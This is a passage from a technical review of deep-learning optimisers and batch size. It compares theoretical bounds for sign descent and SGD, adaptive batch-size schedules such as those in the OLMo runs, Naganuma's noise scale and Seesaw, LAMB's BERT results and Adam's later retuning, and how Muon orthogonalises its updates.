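The theorems so far predict that an adaptive method's advantage can grow with the batch size, but they do not predict that SGD should do better at small batch sizes, as it often did in the experiments by Zhang, Islamov and colleagues. They model this crossover mathematically, using sign descent with momentum in place of Adam and normalised SGD, which divides the momentum by its length, in place of SGD. They use normalised SGD because all their experiments clipped gradients.

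They start from an earlier bound by Kovalev that covers both methods. In their notation $T$ is the number of steps multiplied by the batch size, so it counts training examples. The formulas here write $N$ for that number and keep $T$ for steps. With $\alpha=1-\beta$ for the momentum constant $\beta$, the bound is

$$\frac{\Delta B}{\eta N}+\frac{\rho\sigma\sqrt B}{\alpha N}+\frac{\sqrt\alpha\,\rho\sigma}{\sqrt B}+L\eta+\frac{L\eta}{\alpha},$$

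where $\sigma^2$ is the total gradient variance for one example. For normalised SGD, $\rho=1$ and $L$ is the ordinary smoothness constant, $L_2$. For sign descent, $\rho=\sqrt d$ and $L$ is the constant $L_\infty$, which measures smoothness in the same norm as Xie's $H$. Inserting approximately optimal values of $\eta$ and $\alpha$ for large $N$ gives

$$U=\frac{(L\Delta)^{1/4}\sqrt{\rho\sigma}}{N^{1/4}}+\frac{(\rho\sigma)^2}{\sqrt{L\Delta NB}}+\frac{(L\Delta)^{3/4}B}{\sqrt{\rho\sigma}\,N^{3/4}}.$$

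The comparison depends on the ratio $r=L_\infty/L_2$, which always lies between 1 and $d$. Dividing each term for sign descent by the same term for SGD gives:

| Dependence on batch size | Sign descent's term divided by SGD's | With $d=1{,}000$ and $r=2$ |
|---|---|---|
| None | $(rd)^{1/4}$ | 6.7 |
| Falls as $1/\sqrt B$ | $d/\sqrt r$ | 707 |
| Grows as $B$ | $r^{3/4}/d^{1/4}$ | 0.30 |

Only the term that grows with the batch can favour sign descent, and it does if $r$ is below $d^{1/3}$. SGD can then have the smaller bound at small batch sizes, but sign descent has it once the batch is large enough. If $r$ is above $d^{1/3}$, all three terms favour SGD, so its bound is smaller at every batch size. The threshold $d^{1/3}$ is 10 for a model with 1,000 weights and 1,000 for one with a billion.

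Zhang, Islamov and colleagues illustrate the threshold with a quadratic loss whose curvatures, one for each weight, fall off as a power of their rank. For a model with a billion weights, $r$ is about 21 if the $j$-th largest curvature is proportional to $1/j$, which is far below the threshold. If the curvature is instead proportional to $1/\sqrt j$, $r$ is about 63,000 and SGD does better at every batch size.

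They match most of their experiments to the case with a crossover. Adam led at every batch size on the genome model, which fits the variant where sign descent is ahead from the start, and ResNet50 fits the case above the threshold. But they did not measure $r$ for any of these networks and assigned each one to a case after seeing which optimiser won, so the matches don't test the theoretical model.

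### Whether the crossover survives exact tuning

The predicted crossover depends on an approximation that fails before the crossover. The formulas for the best $\eta$ and $\alpha$ assume a small $\alpha$, and by definition $\alpha$ cannot exceed 1. For normalised SGD, $\alpha$ equals the ratio of the term that grows with the batch to the term that doesn't depend on the batch. A crossover requires this ratio to exceed $(rd)^{1/4}-1$, which is 5.7 for $d=1{,}000$ weights and $r=2$, and at least 83 for a model with 50 million weights.

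None of the five terms in the bound before tuning decreases when $L$ or $\rho$ grows, and $L$ and $\rho$ are both at least as large for sign descent as for SGD. Sign descent's bound is therefore at least as high as SGD's for any choice of $\eta$ and $\alpha$. It must also be at least as high after exact tuning, at every batch size and for every $r$.

That doesn't make SGD the better method, because sign descent's bound applies to $\|G\|_1$ and SGD's to $\|G\|_2$. If the gradient is spread evenly over all $d$ weights, $\|G\|_1$ is $\sqrt d$ times $\|G\|_2$. Dividing sign descent's bound by $\sqrt d$ and rescaling its learning rate gives SGD's formula with $L_2$ replaced by $L_\infty/d$, which is never larger than $L_2$. In this case, sign descent has the better bound at every batch size.

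With exact tuning, SGD wins at every batch size if the gradient is concentrated in one weight, and sign descent does if it is spread evenly. The winner therefore depends on the gradient's shape, not on whether $r$ exceeds $d^{1/3}$. In the evenly spread case, sign descent's lead grows with the batch size from a factor of about $(d/r)^{1/4}$ to about $(d/r)^{1/2}$, or from 4.7 to 22 when $d=1{,}000$ and $r=2$. This growth agrees with the AdaGrad theorems. The measured crossovers may have other causes. On text, better tuning of Adam's $\beta_2$ removed SGD's lead at small batch sizes.

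### From the stand-ins to Adam at scale

None of these theorems covers Adam as developers use it. Some analyse AdaGrad or sign descent instead, and sign descent is fairly close to Adam at large batch. Xie and colleagues come closest, but their best rate needs $1-\beta_2$ to be about $\log T/T$. For 450,000 steps, that puts $\beta_2$ at roughly 0.99997, against the usual 0.95. They left out momentum because it worsens their bound, as it also does in the analysis by Défossez and colleagues. Xie and colleagues suspect that their assumptions miss some important feature of how Transformer losses behave.

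A fixed $L_i$ may also be unrealistic, since curvature changes during training. Liu and colleagues address this with a version of their theorem in which each weight's constant can grow with the size of that weight's gradient. They checked this assumption on GPT-2 during 100 steps of full-gradient Adam on Alpaca. For all the weights they sampled, the local curvature stayed below a linear function of the gradient's size.

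The largest gap in the evidence is how large the constants are in real pretraining. Xie and colleagues estimated the sum of absolute Hessian entries for GPT-2 and found a much smaller smoothness constant for Adam than the usual analysis would give. GPT-2 is about 3,000 times smaller than the largest K2-Horizon model. Zhang, Islamov and colleagues chose the values for their crossover plots instead of measuring them, including a model size of 1,000 weights.

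Measurements on larger models should be possible, because Xie's method computes only the Hessian's product with random vectors, not the whole Hessian, and each product takes about as much compute as a few gradients. Measuring the spread of the gradient at the same checkpoints would show which optimiser these bounds favour for a real language model.

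## Raising the batch size during training

The critical batch size grows during training, so any fixed batch is too large at first or too small later. Suppose the critical batch size is 0.25 million tokens early in a run and 4 million later, and each of the two stretches would take 10,000 steps without gradient noise. The trade-off formulas in the section on critical batch size then give a total of 62,500 steps and 62.5 billion tokens for a fixed batch of 1 million tokens. That batch uses five times the minimum number of tokens in the early stretch and five times the minimum number of steps in the later one. Raising the batch from 0.4 million tokens in the early stretch to 1.6 million in the later one uses the same total number of tokens but takes only 51,250 steps, which is 18% fewer.

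Several runs in the earlier table raise the batch size this way, mostly on schedules that developers chose by hand. Researchers have proposed more systematic rules for when to raise it and by how much.

### Two doublings in an OLMo run

Merrill and colleagues used their measurements of the critical batch size to set a batch-size schedule for OLMo 1B. The run starts with 1,024 documents of 4,096 tokens per batch, or 4.2 million tokens. Whenever the critical batch size reaches twice the current batch size, they double the batch size and multiply the learning rate by $\sqrt2$. The learning rate otherwise follows OLMo's usual cosine decay. Based on their measurements, the two doublings occur at 168 billion and 503 billion tokens.

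Two comparison runs used fixed batches of 1,024 and 4,096 documents, with the learning rate scaled by the same square-root rule. All three runs processed 608 billion tokens under a schedule designed for a much longer run, so the learning rate was still high at that point. Each run then continued for another 50 billion tokens while the learning rate fell to zero.

| Batch size, documents | Loss after 608 billion tokens | Loss after final decay | Steps saved |
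|---|---|---|---|
| 1,024 | 2.6057 | 2.5486 | – |
| 1,024, then 2,048, then 4,096 | 2.5891 | 2.5433 | 43% |
| 4,096 | 2.5962 | 2.5506 | 75% |

The growing batch finished with a loss 0.005 lower than the small batch, in 43% fewer steps. The gap was three times as large before the final learning-rate decay, and the two fixed batches swapped order during the decay, so losses measured at a high learning rate can be misleading. After the decay, the growing batch was slightly better than the small one on C4 but slightly worse on the Pile, another text collection, and on the answers to question-answering benchmarks. Each setting was run only once, so it is safer to treat the growing and small batches as equal.

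The fixed large batch also did surprisingly well, reaching a final loss only 0.007 higher than the growing batch's in less than half as many steps. By the power law used earlier, closing that gap would take at least 1% more tokens, which many developers would gladly accept in exchange for so many fewer steps. The growing batch reached full size only for the last sixth of the 608 billion tokens, so increasing it earlier might have been a better compromise.

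### A noise scale for sign descent

Using the gradient noise scale to guide the batch size takes less compute than using branched training runs, but the noise scale's derivation assumes SGD. Naganuma and colleagues therefore derived noise scales for other optimisers, including sign descent.

Let $g$ be the batch gradient and $G$ the true one. The progress of a sign-descent step depends on how well $\operatorname{sign}(g)$ agrees with $G$:

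$$G^\top\operatorname{sign}(g) = \|g\|_1 - (g-G)^\top\operatorname{sign}(g) \;\ge\; \|g\|_1-\|g-G\|_1.$$

On average, $\|g\|_1$ is at least $\|G\|_1$, because noise tends to lengthen a vector. The average of $\|g-G\|_1$ is at most $\|\sigma\|_1/\sqrt B$, where $\sigma$ lists each weight's standard deviation across single examples. If the loss curves equally in all directions, with curvature 1, a step that moves $d$ weights by $\eta$ incurs a penalty of $d\eta^2/2$. The expected decrease in loss is then at least

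$$\eta\left(\|G\|_1-\frac{\|\sigma\|_1}{\sqrt B}\right)-\frac{d\,\eta^2}{2}.$$

The learning rate that maximises this expression gives a guaranteed decrease of

$$\frac{\|G\|_1^2}{2d}\left(1-\sqrt{\frac{B_{\text{sign}}}{B}}\right)^2, \qquad B_{\text{sign}}=\frac{\|\sigma\|_1^2}{\|G\|_1^2},$$

for batches larger than $B_{\text{sign}}$, the noise scale for sign descent.

The Euclidean noise scale divides the sum of the squared standard deviations by the sum of the squared gradient entries. $B_{\text{sign}}$ takes each sum before squaring, so a few large entries matter less. The two are equal if noise and gradient are both spread evenly over the weights, but can otherwise differ widely.

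| 100 weights | Euclidean noise scale | $B_{\text{sign}}$ |
|---|---|---|
| All gradients 0.1; one standard deviation of 100, the rest 1 | 10,099 | 396 |
| All standard deviations 1; one gradient of 1, the rest 0.01 | 99 | 2,525 |

In the first row, a single noisy weight dominates SGD's step, but sign descent moves that weight no further than any other. In the second, a single clear gradient makes the Euclidean scale small, although the signs of the other 99 gradients are mostly determined by noise. The second case would help explain why the Euclidean scale fell so far below the critical batch size in the OLMo measurements, but those measurements don't include $B_{\text{sign}}$.

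The guaranteed progress is zero at $B_{\text{sign}}$, 25% of its maximum at four times that size and 56% at 16 times. Guaranteed progress per example is highest at four times $B_{\text{sign}}$. These figures are pessimistic, because under the erf formula sign descent makes some progress at any batch size when the noise is bell-shaped. Naganuma and colleagues therefore tune the multiple, choosing $B = B_{\text{sign}}/\theta^2$ with $\theta=0.6$ for language models, which makes the batch 2.8 times the noise scale.

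### Estimating the noise across GPUs

Data-parallel training already produces the numbers that this method needs. If $R$ workers each compute a gradient $g^{(j)}$ on their share of the batch, the variance for weight $i$ is approximately

$$\hat\sigma_i^2=\frac{B}{R-1}\left(\frac1R\sum_{j=1}^R\big(g_i^{(j)}\big)^2-g_i^2\right).$$

The bracket measures how much the workers' gradients differ. The factor in front corrects for the small number of workers and converts the variance of a worker's average into that of a single example. The workers have to exchange their squared gradients as well as their gradients. With one measurement every 100 steps, this added 0.2–0.3% to the training time. The corresponding noise scale for Muon requires more complex matrix calculations, which added 40% for a 1-billion-parameter model.

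The estimate uses the batch gradient in place of the true gradient, so it is too low at small batch sizes. If the gradient were pure Gaussian noise, the true noise scale would be infinite, but the estimate would be only about one and a half times the current batch size. Dividing by $\theta^2$ raises the estimate to about four times the current batch size, so the batch would still grow, but in stages. The researchers also smooth the measurements over time, never let the batch shrink, and raise the learning rate with the square root of the batch size.

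They tested the method on a 160-million-parameter Llama 3 model, trained on 3.2 billion tokens of C4 in sequences of 2,048 tokens. The adaptive runs started at 64 sequences per batch. The table gives validation losses averaged over ten seeds. "Matched" means the sign-descent noise scale for Signum (sign descent with momentum) and AdamW, and Muon's own noise scale for Muon.

| Optimiser | Fixed, 64 | Fixed, 256 | Adaptive, Euclidean | Adaptive, matched | Steps saved, matched |
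|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Signum | 3.374 | 3.446 | 3.384 | 3.371 | 67% |
| AdamW | 3.299 | 3.323 | 3.313 | 3.303 | 67% |
| Muon | 3.304 | 3.341 | 3.318 | 3.306 | 67% |

The last column gives the median saving in steps to reach the best loss of the fixed 64-sequence run. The paper's abstract rounds this down to "up to 66%" and mentions only Signum and Muon. On average, AdamW and Muon ended with a slightly higher loss than with the fixed batch, but the difference was smaller than the variation between seeds. The matched noise scale performed better than the Euclidean one for all three optimisers.

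The results were weaker for a 1-billion-parameter model trained on 22 billion tokens. With Signum, the method roughly matched a fixed batch of 256 sequences in 12% fewer steps. With AdamW, it ended at a loss of 2.802, compared with 2.770 for the fixed batch. The method has therefore worked only on the smaller of the two models when used with AdamW, the optimiser most developers use. The derivation ignores Adam's running averages, and Naganuma and colleagues describe how to include them as an open problem.

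### AdAdaGrad and its convergence proof

Lau, Liu and Kolar (2026), in *ADADAGRAD*, combine AdaGrad with an older rule, the norm test. They first published the method in 2024. The norm test enlarges the batch until

$$\mathbb E\,\|g-G\|_2^2\le\theta^2\,\|G\|_2^2,$$

so that noise never exceeds a set fraction of the gradient. Since the left-hand side shrinks as $1/B$, the test is equivalent to setting the batch to the Euclidean noise scale divided by $\theta^2$.

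The proof for AdaGrad uses a stricter test, which each weight must pass separately. With this test and a smooth, possibly non-convex loss, there is a high probability that the smallest squared gradient norm over $K$ steps is at most a constant divided by $K$. AdaGrad's usual bound shrinks only as $1/\sqrt K$.

This faster rate is measured in steps. Reaching a squared gradient of $\varepsilon^2$ takes on the order of $1/\varepsilon^2$ steps, but the test also requires batches to grow to about $1/\varepsilon^2$ examples as the gradient shrinks. The total is roughly $1/\varepsilon^4$ examples, the same order as for SGD with a fixed batch, so the theorem supports growing batches to save time but not to reduce the amount of data needed.

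Unlike the method in the proof, the practical method uses noise and gradient estimates from the current batch to set the size of the next one. It also replaces the per-weight test, which takes too much computation, with the ordinary norm test. The experiments cover only small image classifiers, and the gains are uneven. On MNIST, a 149-step run with an adaptive batch size averaging about 40,000 images reached 96% accuracy, the same as AdaGrad with a fixed batch of 40,000. With Adam on CIFAR-10, a run with an adaptive batch size reached 90.4% accuracy in 1,126 steps, compared with 89.5% in 1,220 steps for a fixed batch of 8,192 images.

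The 2024 version of AdAdaGrad did not cover distributed training. Its successor, *Adaptive Batch Size Schedules for Distributed Training of Language Models*, adapts the norm test to data and model parallelism by comparing gradients between workers, and provides a convergence proof for Adam. Its noise measure is still Euclidean, a mismatch that Naganuma and colleagues set out to correct.

### Noise that grows with distance

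McCandlish and colleagues explained the growing noise scale by a shrinking gradient. Fazla, Upadhyay and colleagues (2026), in *Why Does Adaptive Batching Help LLM Pretraining?*, propose that the noise grows too. They took untrained OLMo2 models, moved the weights by various distances in random directions, and measured the variance of the gradient on C4 text. The variance rose with the distance $r$ from the starting weights and closely followed a curve of the form

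$$p^2\,r^a+q^2.$$

The exponent $a$ was 0.98 for the model with 100 million weights, 1.38 for 600 million and 1.49 for 1 billion. Most convergence theorems assume a fixed limit on the variance, which corresponds to $a=0$.

If the variance can grow in this way, any algorithm that relies on noisy gradients needs on the order of $\varepsilon^{-(4+a)}$ examples in the worst case to reduce the expected squared gradient to $\varepsilon^2$. Halving $\varepsilon$ takes 16 times as many examples when $a=0$ and 45 times as many when $a=1.49$.

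A rough argument gives the same exponent. If the loss can fall by at most $\Delta$ and the slope is about $\varepsilon$, the weights can travel a distance of about $\Delta/\varepsilon$. The variance at that distance is about $p^2(\Delta/\varepsilon)^a$. SGD usually needs computation proportional to the variance divided by $\varepsilon^4$, which gives $\varepsilon^{-(4+a)}$.

The researchers match this lower bound with SGD and a batch that grows with the distance $r_t$ travelled by step $t$:

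$$B_t=\frac{p^2\,r_t^a+q^2}{s^2},$$

rounded up to a whole number. This keeps the variance of the batch gradient below a chosen level $s^2$. Momentum allows smaller batches at the cost of more steps. With a momentum constant of 0.9, the batch can be 19 times smaller, but the guarantee then requires 19 times as many steps.

The match is only in the order of growth. The proof bounds the total number of examples by counting every step at the largest expected batch size, so it does not show that starting with a small batch uses fewer examples than fixing the batch at that largest size.

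### The OLMo2 runs

In practice, Fazla and colleagues multiply the starting batch by $1+(p^2/q^2)\,r_t^a$, rounded up to a power of two. Because of the rounding, the batch doubles right after the first step. They trained the three models with AdamW on about 20 tokens per weight, using sequences of 2,048 tokens and three seeds per setting.

| Model | Small batch, sequences | Large batch, sequences | Small-batch loss | Large-batch loss | Adaptive loss | Adaptive steps, as a share of small-batch steps |
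|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 million | 32 | 512 | 3.461 | 3.514 | 3.435 | 8.76% |
| 600 million | 32 | 512 | 2.919 | 2.871 | 2.848 | 8.10% |
| 1 billion | 64 | 2,048 | 2.685 | 2.670 | 2.633 | 5.25% |

The adaptive batch had the lowest loss at every size, by a margin well above the variation between seeds. For the largest model, the average batch was about 1,200 sequences. Training time on four GPUs fell by only 20%, from 36 hours to 29, because each large-batch step took much longer. A larger cluster could save more time from the same reduction in steps.

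The theory doesn't fully explain these results. The proofs cover SGD with a constant learning rate, while the runs use AdamW and raise the learning rate with the square root of the batch size. The noise curve also comes from moving untrained weights in random directions, with extra movement in the output layer to imitate training. Training moves the weights in particular directions, and the scheduler doesn't check whether the noise along that path follows the curve.

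The comparison also has gaps. The researchers tuned the learning rate only for the small batch and scaled it for the other runs, which they argue favours the small batch. But they kept $\beta_2$ at 0.95, while the half-life rule would give 0.994–0.997 for these small batches. The best fixed batch may also lie between the two they tried. Bergsma and colleagues swept batch sizes with a model and token budget similar to those of the 600-million-parameter run, and their best batch held 252 sequences. A well-tuned fixed batch of intermediate size would be a harder test for the adaptive schedule.

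### Replacing learning-rate decay with a larger batch

Raising the batch size late in training reduces the effect of gradient noise on the weights, as lowering the learning rate does, but takes fewer steps. Smith, Kindermans and colleagues argued this for image classifiers in *Don't Decay the Learning Rate, Increase the Batch Size* (2018). For SGD, the linear scaling rule allows doubling the batch size whenever the schedule would halve the learning rate.

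Adam needs a different exchange between learning rate and batch size. *Seesaw* (Meterez, Morwani and colleagues, 2025) derives it from normalised SGD, whose effective learning rate is proportional to $\eta\sqrt B$ while noise dominates, as in the argument for the square-root rule. The effect of noise then depends on this rate divided by the batch size, $\eta\sqrt B/B=\eta/\sqrt B$. Halving $\eta$ halves this quantity, and so does dividing $\eta$ by $\sqrt2$ while doubling the batch. Wherever the original schedule would halve $\eta$, Seesaw divides it by $\sqrt2$ and doubles the batch instead.

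Merrill and colleagues instead raised the learning rate by a factor of $\sqrt2$ each time the batch size doubled. This keeps $\eta/\sqrt B$ constant, so the schedule imitates a small-batch run without any extra decay, whereas Seesaw uses batch-size increases to replace the decay.

Meterez and colleagues warn that repeating Merrill's rule would eventually make training unstable, because $\eta\sqrt B$ doubles with each doubling of the batch. The OLMo run trained normally with only two doublings, so the warning applies to longer series of doublings. Seesaw keeps $\eta\sqrt B$ constant, which in their analysis is the fastest the batch can safely grow. Quadrupling the batch at a fixed learning rate would also halve $\eta/\sqrt B$, but such aggressive schedules did worse in a test on a model with 150 million weights.

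For SGD on linear regression, two schedules provably end with errors within a constant factor of each other if they have the same product of two factors, the one that divides the learning rate and the one that multiplies the batch size. The result extends to normalised SGD under the assumption that noise dominates the gradient, but the product then uses the square root of the batch-size factor.

The possible saving in training steps depends on the original learning-rate schedule. Seesaw's batch size is inversely proportional to the learning rate that schedule would have used, so the fraction of steps remaining equals the schedule's average learning rate divided by its peak. For the cosine curve in the Seesaw analysis, this fraction is $2/\pi$, or about 64%, which is a saving of 36%. A linear decay to zero would allow a saving of 50%. Fewer steps shorten training only if the developer has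 enough GPUs for the larger batches near the end.

They trained models on C4 with AdamW and sequences of 1,024 tokens. The learning rate was the best one for the cosine schedule.

| Model | Starting batch, sequences | Cosine loss | Seesaw loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| 150 million | 256 | 3.035 | 3.035 |
| 300 million | 512 | 2.870 | 2.870 |
| 600 million | 1,024 | 2.713 | 2.713 |
| 150 million | 1,024 | 3.121 | 3.132 |
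| 300 million | 1,024 | 2.937 | 2.949 |

The first three runs start near the critical batch size for each model, and Seesaw matches the cosine schedule with about 36% fewer steps. The last two start above it, and Seesaw falls behind. With the smallest model, the gap widens further at starting batches of up to 8,192 sequences. Raising the batch while keeping the learning rate constant does even worse.

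Meterez and colleagues explain the failure using an example with a single weight and a noise-free gradient. SGD's steps shrink with the gradient as the weight approaches the minimum. A normalised step has the same length everywhere, so the weight ends up jumping back and forth across the minimum at a distance set by the learning rate. A larger batch cannot help because there is no noise to remove. Adam at very large batch sizes is close to this case, so it still needs a falling learning rate.

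## LARS, LAMB and Muon: optimisers claimed to beat Adam at large batch

Adam works less well at very large batch sizes, so researchers have proposed new optimisers as well as new schedules. LARS and LAMB make each layer's step length proportional to the norm of its weights, while Muon changes the direction of each weight matrix's update. Most of the evidence that LAMB was better than Adam disappeared once other researchers tuned Adam properly. The evidence for Muon has held up better, although its advantage over AdamW is modest and not clearly specific to large batches.

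### A step length for every layer

With plain SGD, some layers can change far more than others relative to the size of their weights. Suppose one layer has weights of length 100 and a gradient of length 1, while another has weights of length 1 and a gradient of length 10. At a learning rate of 0.1, SGD changes the first layer by 0.1% and the second by 100%. The whole network then needs a lower learning rate to accommodate the second layer, and this hurts most at large batch sizes.

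Yang You and two co-authors introduced LARS in 2017 to solve this problem for image classifiers. You, Li and colleagues (2019), in *Large Batch Optimization for Deep Learning*, applied the same idea to Adam and called the result LAMB. For each layer $\ell$, both methods work as follows:

1. Compute the update $u_\ell$ that the underlying optimiser would make. For LARS this is the momentum, with weight decay included. For LAMB it is Adam's $\hat m/\sqrt{\hat v}$ plus $\lambda w_\ell$.
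2. Divide $u_\ell$ by its own length, so that only its direction remains.
3. Multiply by the length of the layer's weights and by the learning rate.

The update is

$$w_\ell \leftarrow w_\ell - \eta\,\phi(\|w_\ell\|)\,\frac{u_\ell}{\|u_\ell\|}.$$

The function $\phi$ keeps the weight length between a lower and an upper limit. Within those limits, each step changes every layer by the same fraction $\eta$ of its size. At $\eta = 0.005$, both layers in the example change by 0.5%.

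Yang You and colleagues argued that this normalisation makes large-batch training more stable, because a layer's update does not become huge or tiny when its gradient does. Ignoring the gradient's length biases the update, but they expected the bias to be small at large batch sizes, where noise barely alters the gradient's direction. They also noted that the ratio of weight length to gradient length roughly estimates one over the smoothness constant, so layers with sharp curvature should get shorter steps.

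### What the hardware contributed to the 76 minutes

LAMB cut the pretraining of BERT-Large, a model with about 300 million weights, from three days to 76 minutes. The table compares some of the runs. The F1 score measures question answering on SQuAD after fine-tuning, and the chip-hours are calculated from the other columns.

| Optimiser | Sequences per batch | Steps | TPU chips | Time | Chip-hours | F1 |
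|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original recipe | 512 | 1,000,000 | 16 | 81.4 hours | 1,302 | 90.40 |
| LAMB | 512 | 1,000,000 | 16 | 82.8 hours | 1,325 | 91.75 |
| LAMB | 4,096 | 125,000 | 128 | 11.6 hours | 1,480 | 91.14 |
| LAMB | 32,768 | 15,625 | 1,024 | 101 minutes | 1,727 | 91.48 |
| LAMB | 65,536, then 32,768 | 8,599 | 1,024 | 76 minutes | 1,300 | 90.58 |

The speed-up came from using 64 times as many chips. At the original batch size, LAMB took slightly longer than the original recipe, and the 76-minute run used about as many chip-hours as the three-day run. With 32,768 sequences per batch, training on 64 times as many chips was only 49 times as fast, at least partly because the chips had to exchange gradients.

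LAMB's contribution was to keep the F1 score above the original while the number of steps fell 64-fold or more. Without that, the extra chips would have been of little use. The batches were large even by current standards. A batch of 32,768 sequences held 4.2 million tokens for most of the run, when sequences had 128 tokens, and 16.8 million at the end, when they had 512.

LAMB also needed little tuning. Yang You and colleagues raised its learning rate with the square root of the batch size, lengthened the warmup and changed nothing else. LARS fell below the original score at 16,384 sequences and diverged at 32,768. AdamW reached only 88.1 at 16,384, and even after extensive tuning it gave no reasonable result on the schedule of the 76-minute run. The researchers concluded that AdamW did not work well for large-batch BERT training, or was at least hard to tune.

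### What LAMB's theorem proves

The convergence theorem for LAMB resembles the one for sign descent in the section on anisotropic smoothness. It also sets the batch size equal to the number of steps $T$ and leaves out momentum and weight decay, but it uses one smoothness constant per layer instead of one per weight. For a network with $h$ layers and $d$ weights, and without averaging of squared gradients ($\beta_2=0$), the bounds for SGD and LAMB are, apart from constant factors,

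$$\mathbb E\|G\|_2^2\;\lesssim\;\frac{L_{\max}\Delta+\sigma_2^2}{T},\qquad \frac{(\mathbb E\|G\|_1)^2}{d}\;\lesssim\;\frac{L_{\text{avg}}\Delta+\sigma_{\text{sum}}^2/h}{T}.$$

$L_{\max}$ is the largest of the layers' constants and $L_{\text{avg}}$ is their average. If the gradient is spread evenly over the weights, the left-hand sides measure the same thing, and LAMB's curvature term can be up to $h$ times smaller. Yang You and colleagues therefore describe LAMB's rate as significantly better than SGD's. But if the noise is also spread evenly, LAMB's noise term is $d/h$ times as large as SGD's, where $d/h$ is the average number of weights per layer.

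The theorem gives a much weaker guarantee when LAMB uses a running average of squared gradients, as it did in the BERT runs. The bound on the squared gradient then falls only as $1/\sqrt T$ over $T$ steps, so taking 100 times as many steps reduces it tenfold, compared with 100-fold for SGD.

Neither version shows that LAMB converges faster than Adam. Nado, Shallue and colleagues (2021), in *A Large Batch Optimizer Reality Check*, derived a bound for Adam with the same dependence on $T$. The Adam bound has far worse constants, with a factor of about a million at $\beta_2=0.999$ compared with about 32 in LAMB's bound. But Nado and colleagues consider all these bounds too loose to predict anything about how the optimisers perform in practice.

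### Adam after proper tuning

Nado and colleagues repeated the BERT experiment with the same data, model and step counts, but tuned Adam (with AdamW's weight decay) separately for each of the two sequence lengths.

| Sequences per batch | Steps | LAMB's F1 | Adam's F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 32,768 | 15,625 | 91.48 | 91.58 |
| 65,536, then 32,768 | 8,599 | 90.58 | 91.04 |
| 65,536 | 7,818 | – | 90.46 |

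Adam did slightly better than LAMB at equal numbers of steps. With a batch size of 65,536 sequences throughout, Adam came within 0.12 points of the fine-tuning score of LAMB's shortest run, in 9% fewer steps. At a batch size of 32,768, Adam also had the lower pretraining loss (1.277 against 1.342), which measures optimisation more directly than a score after fine-tuning.

The earlier Adam baseline inherited two faults from the public BERT code. First, the code omitted Adam's bias correction. With $\beta_1=0.9$, $\beta_2=0.999$ and a constant gradient, this makes the first step 3.2 times as long as it should be, and the ratio grows to 6.6 after about a dozen steps. Warmup limits the damage because the learning rate is still low then. Second, the code mistakenly applied the learning-rate decay during warmup, which made the rate drop suddenly when the decay phase began. Nado and colleagues counted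 more than 3,000 copies of this code on GitHub.

The first fault barely affects LAMB. Omitting the correction multiplies the whole update by a single factor, which cancels when LAMB divides the update by its length, apart from a small effect through weight decay. Part of LAMB's apparent advantage may therefore have come from a bug in Adam's code. How large a part is unknown, because Nado and colleagues fixed the bugs and retuned Adam at the same time.

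The tuned settings were far from the defaults. In the short-sequence phase, the best $\beta_2$ found was 0.989 at a batch of 32,768 sequences and 0.865 at 65,536. A lower $\beta_2$ at a larger batch fits the half-life rule, but the drop is steeper than the rule predicts.

The remaining argument for LAMB was that it needed less tuning. Most phases of the Adam runs took up to 30 random tuning trials, and the last phase at 65,536 sequences took 130. However, LAMB had no advantage in a separate test on the ResNet-50 image classifier. With only the learning rate and weight decay tuned, Adam reached 76.2% or 76.4% accuracy, depending on $\epsilon$, and LAMB reached 76.3%. LAMB's result also depended on using Adam for the biases and normalisation layers, and its accuracy was only 27.3% when it was applied to every layer.

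A small choice can easily change whether LARS or Nesterov momentum, a variant of ordinary momentum, does better in a comparison. Each optimiser trained ResNet-50 for 2,512 steps with 32,768 images per batch. The table gives median accuracies over 50 runs.

| Shape of warmup | Nesterov momentum | LARS |
|---|---|---|
| Linear | 75.79% | 75.97% |
| Quadratic | 75.92% | 75.69% |

LARS beats Nesterov momentum with linear warmup but loses to it with quadratic warmup. If researchers tune the schedule for a new optimiser and then reuse it for the baseline, they can give the new optimiser a lead that doesn't come from its update rule. Such details matter more in runs with fewer steps, so comparisons at large batch sizes are especially prone to this error.

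### How Muon changes a weight matrix

Adam and LAMB rescale the entries of a weight matrix without regard to their positions in rows and columns. Muon, which Keller Jordan and colleagues introduced in 2024, treats the matrix as a whole. It keeps a momentum matrix $M$ and decomposes it as

$$M = U\Sigma V^\top.$$

This is the singular value decomposition, which expresses $M$ as a sum of simple patterns, each linking one direction in the layer's input to one direction in its output. The singular values, on the diagonal of $\Sigma$, are the strengths of these patterns. Muon sets them all to 1 and moves the weights by $-\eta\,UV^\top$.

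Take the momentum matrix

$$M=\begin{pmatrix}2&1\\1&2\end{pmatrix},\qquad \operatorname{sign}(M)=\begin{pmatrix}1&1\\1&1\end{pmatrix},\qquad UV^\top=\begin{pmatrix}1&0\\0&1\end{pmatrix}.$$

The $2 \times 2$ matrix $M$ has singular values 3 and 1. Sign descent, the stand-in for Adam, makes all four entries equal, which gives an update with singular values 2 and 0 and so loses the weaker direction. Muon gives both directions the same nonzero singular value.

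Computing an exact decomposition at every step would be too slow. Muon instead divides $M$ by its length to get $X_0$ and repeats the Newton–Schulz iteration, usually five times:

$$X_{k+1}=aX_k+b\,(X_kX_k^\top)X_k+c\,(X_kX_k^\top)^2X_k,$$

with $a=3.4445$, $b=-4.7750$ and $c=2.0315$. Each iteration leaves the patterns alone and changes a singular value $s$ to $as+bs^3+cs^5$. Starting values of 0.995, 0.1 and 0.01 all end up at about 0.7 after five iterations. In general the results lie between about 0.7 and 1.3, which is close enough in practice.

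Muon and Adam both make the update's size nearly independent of the gradient's size, and both strengthen weak parts of the gradient relative to strong ones. For a matrix with a single entry, Muon without momentum is sign descent. Adam evens out the update across individual weights, while Muon evens it out across the matrix's singular directions. If the input or output directions of a layer are rotated, Muon's update rotates with them, but Adam's can change completely. Muon also keeps no running average of squared gradients, so it has no $\beta_2$.

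### Tokens needed for the same loss

The best evidence on Muon and batch size comes from a team at the company Essential AI. Shah, Polloreno and colleagues (2025), in *Practical Efficiency of Muon for Pretraining*, trained models with 100 million to 4 billion weights on web text and Python code. They measured how many tokens each optimiser needed to reach a target loss $L$ at batch size $B$ and took the ratio

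$$R_L(B)=\frac{\text{tokens needed by AdamW}}{\text{tokens needed by Muon}}.$$

The most detailed sweep covered 13 batch sizes from 128,000 to 16 million tokens on models with 500 million weights. Muon needed 10–15% fewer tokens than AdamW. The ratio of AdamW's token count to Muon's was therefore about 1.11 to 1.18, and it did not fall as the batch grew.

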